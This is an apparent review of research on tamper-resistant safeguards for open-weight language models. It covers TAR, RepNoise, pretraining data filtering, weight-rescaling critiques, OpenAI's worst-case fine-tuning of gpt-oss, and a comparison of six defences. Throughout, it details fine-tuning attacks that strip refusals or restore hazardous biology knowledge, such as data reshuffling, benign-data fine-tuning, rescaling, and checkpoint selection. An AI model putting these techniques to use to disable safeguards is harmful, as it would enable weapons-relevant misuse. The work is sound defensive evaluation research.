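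It is less clear how large gradients caused the damage. The attacks used AdamW, which rescales each gradient, so a gradient 100 times larger doesn't produce a step 100 times larger. More likely, the damage occurred because a large gradient means the loss changes very quickly with the weights, so even a step of normal size can overshoot badly.

Large early gradients could also make the later steps smaller. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of the size of past ones, and with its usual settings a single very large gradient affects this average for thousands of steps. Suppose the first gradient for some weight is 100 times as large as every later one. Step 100 then moves the weight by only about a tenth of the learning rate, and step 1,000 by about 38% of it. The first 1,000 steps together move the weight about as far as 240 steps of normal size. This is an invented example, not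 a measurement of TAR, but it shows how a long run can train a model no more than a much shorter one would.

The early instability is surprising given TAR's design. Tamirisa and colleagues rejected the older loss because it disrupted only the first few steps of an attack. Their replacement worked throughout the 64 simulated steps, and in longer attacks the model's predictions stayed close to maximum entropy for about 200 steps. But this resistance largely failed against the steadier schedule, which the simulations did not include.

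### From thousands of steps to hundreds

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) published a revised version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The abstract of the 2024 version says that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They changed "thousands" to "hundreds" in the revised abstract and also changed the experiments.

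| Biosecurity experiments | 2024 version | ICLR version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 28 | 26 |
| Usual length of an attack | 1,000 steps | 500 steps |
| WMDP-Bio before attack | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| WMDP-Bio after attack (average) | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| General knowledge before attack | 54.9% | 54.7% |

An appendix to the revised version describes two problems found after the first release. One was that the retain set contained a significant amount of text that belonged in the forget set, so the defence was partly training the model to keep knowledge it was meant to remove. Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data and trained new models.

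The other problem was that a software library had replaced the random seeds that the researchers chose with a default one. As a result, the attacks in the original test used only data orders that had also occurred in the simulated attacks. Once Tamirisa and colleagues corrected this, they confirmed that resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the data. In five repeats of one attack, the loss stayed high for about 500 steps and then varied from run to run. They report that nearly all their attacks showed consistent resistance up to 500 steps.

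Even at that length, some attacks worked. The revised version gives the accuracy after each attack, averaged over three seeds. Of the 26 results for biosecurity, 18 were at or below 30%, but the other eight ranged from 43% to 68%. The text's description of accuracy as near random chance for "nearly all attacks" is therefore generous. The chemical and cybersecurity versions resisted the attacks better, with no result above 38%, although the undefended model itself scored only 48% and 46% on those tests.

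TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues made a version meant to keep refusing harmful requests, then attacked it by training for ten epochs on 541 examples of compliance, or about 170 steps at a batch size of 32. The attack success rate averaged 63.9% over five such attacks, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. Before any attack, the TAR version already complied more often than the ordinary one (31.4% compared with 14.7%).

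### RepNoise and knowledge that was still there

Qi and colleagues also re-tested Representation Noising, or RepNoise, a method that Domenic Rosati and colleagues introduced in 2024. It is meant to stop harmful fine-tuning from removing a model's refusals. Its training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{retain}} - \alpha L_{\text{forget}} + \beta L_{\text{noise}}$$

The first term preserves ordinary performance. The second makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, and the third pushes the model's representations of those answers towards random noise. Rosati and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat and reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues give a batch size of four for one epoch of this attack. At that batch size, 10,000 examples take 2,500 steps.

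The original code presented the examples in the same order every time. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times, the most successful runs at two of the three learning rates made the model almost as harmful as an undefended one. Rosati and colleagues had acknowledged that higher learning rates could break the defence, but these two rates were within the range they had tested. Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used to train and attack the model, so the original result is weak evidence of how it would respond to unfamiliar requests.

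RepNoise also failed after training on harmless data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the defended model separately on two sets of 100 examples with no harmful requests, one using the obedient persona described earlier and the other using ordinary instructions. At their batch size, 25 epochs take about 50 steps. Both sets largely restored the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Since neither set contained harmful information, RepNoise must have left much of that information in the model.

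For TAR, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on biology texts from the retain set, which the defence was supposed to leave alone. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio largely recovered. This is slightly weaker evidence than the RepNoise result, because a language model had selected the texts for the retain set and may have included some relevant material. But the run covered the retain set only about one and a half times, so it more likely restored access to old knowledge than taught the subject again.

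Tamirisa and colleagues had reported a seemingly opposite result. In the 2024 version, 800 steps of training on economics texts raised accuracy on economics questions from 56.7% to 64.2% and left accuracy on WMDP-Bio at 24.0%. The two runs are similar in length, but the economics run used a tenth of the peak learning rate and a more distant subject. Either of these differences, which the step count doesn't show, could explain why the safeguard survived.

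In the first TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released, some of the knowledge was accessible without any fine-tuning. The model scored about 25% on the standard WMDP test, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and let the model write full answers, its accuracy rose above 45%. GPT-4o or human readers identified which option the model had chosen. The second model, which Tamirisa and colleagues trained on the cleaned data, did not have this weakness.

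### What the defended model lost

The second model's improvement came with worse answers to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues asked both TAR models 100 basic questions, such as what microbiology is, and used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the answers, a rough guide to their fluency. The average was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second, which often produced nonsense.

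The damage extended well beyond biology.

| Test | Undefended | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful answers to 330 requests (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

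Tamirisa and colleagues had used MMLU to check general ability in these experiments, and scores on it fell by only about ten percentage points. MMLU requires a model to choose one of four letters, whereas the maths, reasoning and programming tests require it to write out an answer. Qi and colleagues say scores on those tests fell so far because the model's output was often nonsensical. They tried two prompt formats for each test and reported the better score, so an unsuitable format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

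The last row shows a side effect: a model trained to withhold biological knowledge became more likely to comply with harmful requests in general. Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR's training undid some of the model's earlier refusal training, much as ordinary fine-tuning does.

Developers can weaken the defence to make the model more useful, but this also makes it less resistant to attacks. When Tamirisa and colleagues reduced λ<sub>TR</sub> from 4 to 1, the model's general knowledge score rose from 54.9% to 62.5%, but its average accuracy on WMDP-Bio after attacks also rose, from 31.3% to 40.8%.

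### Higher costs for attackers, and a rating for safes

Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still make attacks harder in some cases. Tamirisa and colleagues similarly describe tamper resistance as a supplement to other measures, saying that it increases the initial effort an attack requires but that attackers can eventually get around it.

TAR may greatly increase the number of steps an attack needs. One attack on a model protected by an older method took fewer than 20 steps to lower the loss to the level at which hazardous knowledge often returns. Successful attacks on TAR typically lasted 500 or 1,000 steps, and some needed several attempts. These attacks are still quick in absolute terms, since even the 10,000-step biology attack by O'Brien and colleagues took only about 17 hours.

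Most of the extra effort may go into working out why the first attempts fail, which has to be done only once because anyone can reuse a published explanation. A developer can release a better-protected model later, but Tamirisa and colleagues note that nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

Qi and colleagues compare the problem to the certification of safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has to withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts, and a buyer can judge whether that is enough. A claim that a model resists 5,000 steps includes the equivalent of the 15 minutes but not the tools. For TAR, a complete claim would have to specify that it covers full fine-tuning but not LoRA, along with the training schedule and the number of attempts.

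## Teaching a model knowledge that was filtered out of its training

TAR trains a finished model to withhold what it has already learned. A developer can also leave the dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, the source of the 10,000-step biology attack mentioned earlier. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. A 2026 study disputes that missing knowledge explains this resistance.

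### A keyword list and a classifier

The filter begins with a keyword search. To build the keyword list, O'Brien and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to extract scientific terms from 15,231 research papers on biology relevant to weapons. They dropped terms that were also common in general biology, which left 6,178. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT that they trained on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate how likely a document is to be hazardous. The filter removes any document whose estimated probability is above about 1%.

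On a test set of research papers, the keyword search caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but 42% of the papers it flagged were harmless. It let about 92% of the training documents through without further checks, which saved computing power. Building both stages and running them over all the data took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train one model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more academic text and more instructions. They trained one model on all the data. The strong filter removed every document that the keyword search flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter was identical in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, so it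 removed only 4.96% there.

This table gives the scores before any attack. General ability is the average of four tests.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, reduced test | WMDP-Bio, options never side by side | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing (25%) when the answer options never appeared together. They scored 34% to 35% on the version that showed the options together, so they had kept some relevant knowledge or some skill at guessing. O'Brien and colleagues also gave the unfiltered and weak-filter models extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two percentage points, so unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests does not explain the filtered models' lower scores.

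Filtering therefore lowered the score by 8 to 12 points, and an attack can at first recover only those points. A score based on 868 questions has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. The difference between the models is therefore real, but a small recovery would be hard to detect.

### The attack and its harmless control

O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model by fine-tuning it for two epochs on 24,453 papers about threat-related biology. They ran the attack four times per model, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA.

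For comparison, the researchers attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking. This method trains LoRA matrices so that hazardous text produces internal representations at right angles to the ones it produced before, while the representations of harmless text stay the same. A second version also disturbed the model's activations during training to draw out hazardous answers, and trained the model to resist these disturbances. They left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute and damages a model's other abilities.

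Before the attack, circuit breaking did better than filtering on the reduced multiple-choice test and slightly worse when the options never appeared together. Under fine-tuning, the filtered models resisted best on both tests. O'Brien and colleagues plotted these results over 10,000 steps but did not tabulate accuracy at particular steps. Their claim is comparative, so the filtered models may still have learned some of the missing knowledge. Under attack, the filtered models came second only on the multiple-choice test, and only when the attack altered activations instead of weights.

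O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models with the same settings on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Wikipedia articles are unlikely to teach a model much about weapons-related biology, so the circuit-broken model must still have had that knowledge.

The attack may have been weaker than it looks. The paper gives one learning rate, 0.00002, for all four runs. That is two-thirds of the best rate for full fine-tuning but a fiftieth of the best rate for LoRA, according to O'Neill and colleagues' figures, which come from other models and datasets. If those figures apply here, the two LoRA runs barely changed the model, and the published curves average all four runs. O'Brien and colleagues say they tuned their attacks to be as strong as possible, but that other attacks could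 probably extract more.

### Restoring knowledge and inserting it

Suppressed knowledge returns fast because fine-tuning on some of it can restore the rest. Suppose a model knows 1,000 facts about a subject and a safeguard blocks all of them through one internal change. Fine-tuning on 50 of the facts can reverse that change and bring back the other 950. If the model never learned the subject, training on 50 facts teaches it little more than those 50.

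Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test on this principle. They applied unlearning to a model, fine-tuned it on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, and tested it on others. They then compared the result with the original model after the same fine-tuning:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after fine-tuning}}$$

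For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88%, and Deeb and Roger concluded that unlearning had hidden most of the information without removing it. But guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 42% if the original model scored 60% on four-option questions. In that case, a rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 53%, roughly four-fifths of the way from guessing to full recovery.

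Much shorter attacks can also work. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists nine fine-tuning attacks on unlearned models, none longer than 50 steps. The two shortest took one and two steps on 64 examples. O'Brien and colleagues cite this work among the studies that removed safeguards within several hundred steps.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) provides further evidence that the knowledge was still in the models. Its experiments used models whose internal representations had been redirected to make them unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Fine-tuning on a few hazardous or related texts fully restored the knowledge. Training on texts from one subject also restored knowledge of the other, which those texts could hardly have taught.

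In the same experiments, training on WikiText restored nothing, but in *Deep Ignorance* it quickly undid circuit breaking. The two studies used different unlearning methods, and *Deep Ignorance* trained for thousands of steps instead of on a small number of samples. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

### The length of earlier attacks

For each of the eleven attack studies, O'Brien and colleagues list the longest attack used to bring out hazardous biological knowledge. Three of the studies, by Hu and colleagues (2024), Fan and colleagues (2025) and Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), stopped at 20 steps or fewer. A fourth, by Qian and colleagues (2025), reached 1,470 steps with only 735 different examples.

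The last column of the table is the maximum number of steps multiplied by the maximum batch size. This product is an upper limit, because O'Brien and colleagues recorded the two maximums separately and they may come from different runs.

| Study | Most steps | Largest batch | Most distinct examples | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 8 | 4 | 15 | 32 |
| Fan and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 20 | 60 |
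| Che and colleagues | 16 | 64 | 128 | 1,024 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 20 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 398 | 32 | 1,273 | 12,736 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 54,258 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 50,000 | 64,000 |
| Qian and colleagues | 1,470 | 4 | 735 | 5,880 |
| Deeb and Roger | 1,570 | 4 | 628 | 6,280 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
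| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 80,000 | 160,000 |

At least one row needs correcting. Che and colleagues list attacks of 50 steps and 400 examples, well above the 16 and 128 given here. (Their own list also has an error. It gives 25 steps for a run that should take 50, since it made two passes over 400 examples at a batch size of 16.)

The row for Tamirisa and colleagues matches the revised version of the TAR paper. In the 2024 version, the two 5,000-step attacks each processed twice as many examples as the attack by O'Brien and colleagues, who describe theirs as the longest of all by steps multiplied by batch size.

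The table also gives the planned length of each attack, which can be far longer than the attack needed. Łucki and colleagues' 3,000 steps are therefore not evidence that any safeguard lasted that long.

### How far the claim reaches

In a University of Oxford press release, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, writing that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms because anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. Training one of their models took about 15,600 GPU hours, while an attack took 34 on a newer type of GPU.

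O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training data. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material could be harder to collect than this relatively harmless substitute. But an attacker who already has the data can train on it for more epochs. Gekhman and colleagues' model took up to 50 epochs to learn a set of unfamiliar facts, while the attack on the filtered models lasted only two. Ten epochs on the same papers would take about 50,000 steps, or 85 hours on the same two processors. O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether the filtered models would catch up with longer training.

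The experiments also used models that were weak for their size. The unfiltered model scored 53% on the full WMDP-Bio test, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72%. None of the models had the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot or an agent, and all the tests were multiple-choice questions about facts.

Filtering gives no protection when the information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered them well if they could read the abstract. With circuit breaking added, the models failed to use the answer even when the prompt contained it. But no combination of defences worked when the models were fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may add little here, since a person with the same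 search tool as the model could read the source directly.

Teaching the model false biology did not improve on filtering either. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong information and added the rewritten papers to the last phase of training. This seemed to make the model learn multiple-choice answers slightly more slowly during an attack, but it often raised scores on other tests. They suspect the false papers made the model more familiar with biological language and so better at guessing.

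Filtering training data seems to protect a model's refusals less well than it keeps out specific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues took two chat models from another research group, each with 1.7 billion weights, and fine-tuned them on harmful data for 1,218 steps. One of the models had originally been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. It resisted the fine-tuning only slightly better than the ordinary model, and it was easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for a general willingness to help with harmful requests. This is consistent with the finding that ten examples can remove a model's refusals.

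### The same model with differently scaled weights

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenge the explanation that filtered models learn slowly because they lack knowledge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the number of training steps needed to teach a model the filtered knowledge depends partly on how its weights are scaled, and that an attacker can change this scaling without affecting the model's answers.

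A model with two weights is enough to see how this works. Suppose that its output is *ab*, that the correct output is 1, and that the loss is (*ab* − 1)²/2. A small step of gradient descent changes the output by about

$$\eta\,(1 - ab)\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the output is 0.1 and the last factor is 1.01. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.01, the output is still 0.1, but the last factor is about 100, so the second version initially learns about 100 times as fast.

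Language models can also be rescaled in this way. Rosati and colleagues rescaled the *Deep Ignorance* models and fine-tuned them on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps, with three runs of each version.

| Model | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
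| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned the training examples as well as the unfiltered one. Slowing down the unfiltered model made it look about as resistant as the filtered model, although it had been trained on all the hazardous text.

Rosati and colleagues write that the earlier results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the way the weights are scaled. That goes beyond their evidence. On held-out examples, the filtered model rescaled to learn faster was still six points behind the unfiltered one, though with three runs this could be chance. The main comparison also doesn't show how quickly the unfiltered model would learn if an attacker rescaled it too. The attack covered less than 3% of the original 10,000 steps and used plain gradient descent. The proof does not cover Adam, which adjusts the size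 of each weight's updates itself. Later in the paper, they limit their conclusion to these runs and this length of training.

Their mathematical argument is stronger. They describe a model that receives a number *X*, either −1 or 1, and should return the same number. It returns *aX*, and its developer releases it with *a* = 0, so its output contains no information about the right answer. The loss is (*a* − 1)²/2 and its gradient at zero is −1, so one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 sets *a* to 1 and makes every answer correct. The model lacked the knowledge, but the rest of its structure was already suited to using it. Similarly, a language model trained on a lot of ordinary biology may need less training on a dangerous branch of it than its lack of knowledge about that branch suggests.

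Rescaling can also speed up the recovery of suppressed knowledge. In one pair of runs on a very small language model after unlearning, it reduced recovery time from 280 steps to 25.

### Filtering in other models

Other experiments, mostly on smaller models, support the view that filtering outlasts unlearning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine from the training data instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. It was also ten times as robust to fine-tuning attacks as a leading unlearning method.

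*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further by suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. It alternated ordinary training on filtered data with steps that raised the loss on the unwanted text. It then measured how much fine-tuning the model needed to predict unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At one billion weights, the model needed over 20 times as many tokens as one trained on filtered data alone. Stronger suppression made the model worse at predicting the text it was meant to keep, but this trade-off improved in larger models.

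Counting the tokens a model needs to catch up is more informative than reporting that it withstood a fixed-length attack. But the objection about scaling still applies. Deliberately raising the loss may leave the weights in a state where the model learns slowly, and an attacker might be able to correct that without more data.

It is less clear whether filtering works for models trained on biological sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from Evo 2, a genome model whose training data excluded certain viral genomes. Fine-tuning on the excluded genomes improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities, but nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed. The study therefore trains protein models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering to measure how much computation recovery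 takes, using an unfiltered model as the baseline.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that filtering creates more durable safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering than when it targets a narrow scientific topic. They consider it unclear whether larger models, which often learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. They also think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

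### OpenAI attacks its own open models

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, with access to web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

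In this test, Wallace and colleagues wanted to find the highest capability that a skilled attacker could reach and compare it with what other models could already do. They did not measure how many training steps a safeguard would last. Web access also made the biology test more realistic than a test of memory alone, since O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering does not stop a model from using information provided in its context.

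The fine-tuned models performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", a risk level in its safety framework, in both subjects. gpt-oss might slightly extend what open-weight models could do in biology, but Wallace and colleagues judged that it did not substantially advance the frontier. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even strong fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training systems did not bring gpt-oss-120b to the High level. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well.

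These results contributed to the decision to release the models. They are hard to compare with the other attacks because Wallace and colleagues did not report the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps, as O'Brien and colleagues note. Outsiders also can't tell whether the models had stopped improving when training ended. Wallace and colleagues also tried a form of data filtering on gpt-oss and, according to Casper and colleagues, found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues suggest that the success of filtering may depend on implementation details that developers often don't publish.

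The comparison with o3 and other open models also reflects what was available in August 2025. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than three million times a month. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune it using methods and data that did not exist when OpenAI ran its test.

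## Six defences measured over 3,375 steps of attack

A test that stops after a fixed number of steps can't show whether a defence has blocked an attack or only delayed it. Zloczower and colleagues therefore ran one kind of attack against six defences for 3,375 steps, testing each model at 21 points. Harmfulness rose in every run, though only slightly for one defence on one of the four models.

### Blocking the attack or ruining the model

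The study begins with a survey of fifteen defences, ten of them published since 2025. It counts an attack as successful only if the fine-tuned model meets two conditions:

$$L_h(\theta_{\text{atk}}) \le \tau_h \quad\text{and}\quad L_c(\theta_{\text{atk}}) \le \tau_c$$

θ<sub>atk</sub> stands for the weights after the attack, *L<sub>h</sub>* for the loss on harmful answers and *L<sub>c</sub>* for the loss on ordinary tasks. The thresholds τ<sub>h</sub> and τ<sub>c</sub> mark the losses the attacker would accept. The attacker needs the model to give harmful answers and to remain capable enough for those answers to be useful, and a defence can try to prevent either.

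Twelve of the fifteen defences try to stop harmful training from making progress, an approach Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring. They might reduce the gradient of the harmful loss to almost zero at the released weights, make that gradient point in a direction that doesn't help the attacker, or keep the harmful loss high throughout a simulated attack. TAR and RepNoise, whose re-tests appear in an earlier section, both use anchoring.

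The other three defences use self-destruction. They let the attacker reduce the harmful loss, but doing so makes the model's general abilities collapse, so the model complies with harmful requests but can no longer give useful help.

### Four loss templates

The survey also sorts the defences into four templates by the loss they train on. All four include an ordinary alignment loss, *L*<sub>align</sub> = *L<sub>s</sub>* + *L<sub>c</sub>*, where *L<sub>s</sub>* rewards refusing harmful requests.

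Template 1 trains the model to stay aligned when something disturbs it:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$$

Δ is the set of disturbances the defender allows for, and the maximum picks out the worst of them. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) found that harmful fine-tuning makes a model's internal representations drift, so they disturb those representations during alignment. This prepares the model for an attacker who moves it no further than Δ allows.

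Template 2 tries to destroy the information that an attack would exploit:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta; D_h)$$

This is the general form of the RepNoise loss described earlier. *R*<sub>purge</sub> stands for any term that removes useful structure from the model's representations of the harmful data, *D<sub>h</sub>*. Such a defence can scramble only the representations that exist when the defender trains the model, and an attacker can change them again with later training.

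Template 3 looks ahead to a simulated attack:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_h)$$

*R* penalises whatever the defender does not want to see at θ′, the weights after the simulated attack. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate one harmful step of fixed length α and penalise the resulting fall in harmful loss. For a small step, that fall is approximately

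$$L_h(\theta) - L_h(\theta') \approx \alpha \lVert \nabla L_h(\theta) \rVert$$

so Booster mainly teaches the model to have a small harmful gradient at release. The attacker it plans for takes a single step. TAR uses the same template with 64 steps.

Template 3 can also be used to make a model self-destruct. The method in *CTRAP* (2025) simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to output a fixed error token in ordinary conversation. In the paper's own tests, the model did not self-destruct during harmless fine-tuning, and it self-destructed more slowly when the attacker mixed harmless data with harmful data.

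Template 4 ties harmful learning directly to a loss of ability, without simulating an attack:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta; D_h, D_c)$$

*D<sub>c</sub>* is a set of ordinary tasks. The method in *SDD* (2025) trains the model to respond to harmful requests with well-written but unrelated answers. If an attacker then trains the model to answer those requests properly, this is meant to damage its general ability to follow instructions.

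*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) creates the link through gradients instead. A harmful training step with learning rate η changes the loss on ordinary tasks by about

$$-\eta\, \nabla L_h \cdot \nabla L_c$$

The defence trains the model so that the harmful and ordinary gradients point in opposite directions, and each harmful step therefore raises the ordinary loss. This works only while the gradients stay opposed during the attack. The paper also warns that an attack of only a few steps may do too little damage to the model, and adds a term to the loss that makes attacks take longer. Self-destructive defences may therefore be most vulnerable to short attacks, whereas anchoring defences are more vulnerable to long ones.

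The boundaries between templates are not sharp. Zloczower and colleagues place the defence AntiDote under template 3 in their main table but under template 1 in an appendix.

### Seventy-two attacks on defended models

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defences. Vaccine and two others represent template 1, Booster and CTRAP represent template 3, and SDD represents template 4.

One of the other two defences is VAA, from *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025). It begins with a trial run of harmful fine-tuning on data that is 10% harmful, and counts how often the model's answer to each safety example changes from safe to harmful. It then gives extra weight to the examples whose answers changed this way at least once. The other defence is an unlearning method by Fan and colleagues that searches for model weights around which the loss is flat.

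The researchers applied each of the six defences to four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They attacked the 24 defended models, and the four originals for comparison, at peak learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001. That makes 84 runs, 72 of them on defended models. Every run used LoRA to train on the same 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs.

For each run, the researchers drew a cost curve, which plots harmfulness and capability against the amount of attack training. Harmfulness is the mean StrongREJECT score explained earlier. Capability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests with 600 questions in total, so its sampling error is about two percentage points. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score roughly 0.25 or a little more.

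At the end of the attack, all 72 defended models were more harmful than at release. The increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520 and averaged 0.372. In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. When a defence did delay the attack, the delay was therefore usually short.

Llama-3.1 gave the clearest result. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. Differences that small could come from the choice of test requests.

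The table shows how much the outcome varied elsewhere at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

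Vaccine failed on both measures, since the attacked Llama-2 was more harmful and more capable than at release. CTRAP is meant to make a model collapse under attack, but the attacked Zephyr lost only about seven percentage points of capability and became far more harmful.

VAA on Zephyr is the real exception, with harmfulness staying at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates. But the defence had already lowered Zephyr's capability from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack. If guessing scores 0.25, that is a loss of more than half of what the model could do beyond guessing. Some of its apparent resistance may come from a weaker model writing less useful answers, which the StrongREJECT judge would also mark down. The cost curves can't distinguish this effect from real resistance to fine-tuning.

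### One cost curve with several verdicts

The run with VAA on Qwen3 shows how much a defence's apparent effectiveness depends on when the test stops. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363, about 50% higher than the 0.241 measured after the last step. It hardly changed in the first few steps because the learning rate was still close to zero.

Under VAA, an anchoring defence, capability had dropped from 0.455 to 0.255 by the end of the attack, which is about the level of guessing. A model in that state probably writes poor answers to every request, harmful or not, so the late fall in harmfulness doesn't mean that the defence recovered. The final checkpoint is still a success for the defender, but it came from the model losing its general capability.

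An attacker can save checkpoints during training and use the best one, so the most important number is the model's capability when its harmfulness peaks. If Qwen3's capability was still, say, 0.43 when its harmfulness reached 0.363, the attacker had a usable model and the defence failed. If capability had already fallen to 0.30, the attacker gained much less. Zloczower and colleagues plot capability at every checkpoint but give only the first and last values in the text.

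A simple way to combine the two curves is to set a minimum acceptable capability, *c*<sub>min</sub>, and record the most harmful checkpoint that meets it:

$$B(T) = \max\{H(t) : t \le T,\; C(t) \ge c_{\text{min}}\}$$

*H*(*t*) and *C*(*t*) are harmfulness and capability after *t* steps, and *T* is the length of the attack. Unlike the final score, *B* can never fall as the attack continues, but it does depend on where the minimum is set. The capability of the final CTRAP model on Zephyr fell by 13%, so it would narrowly fail to count as a successful attack if the limit were a 10% relative loss, but would count as one of the most successful attacks in the table if the limit were 15%.

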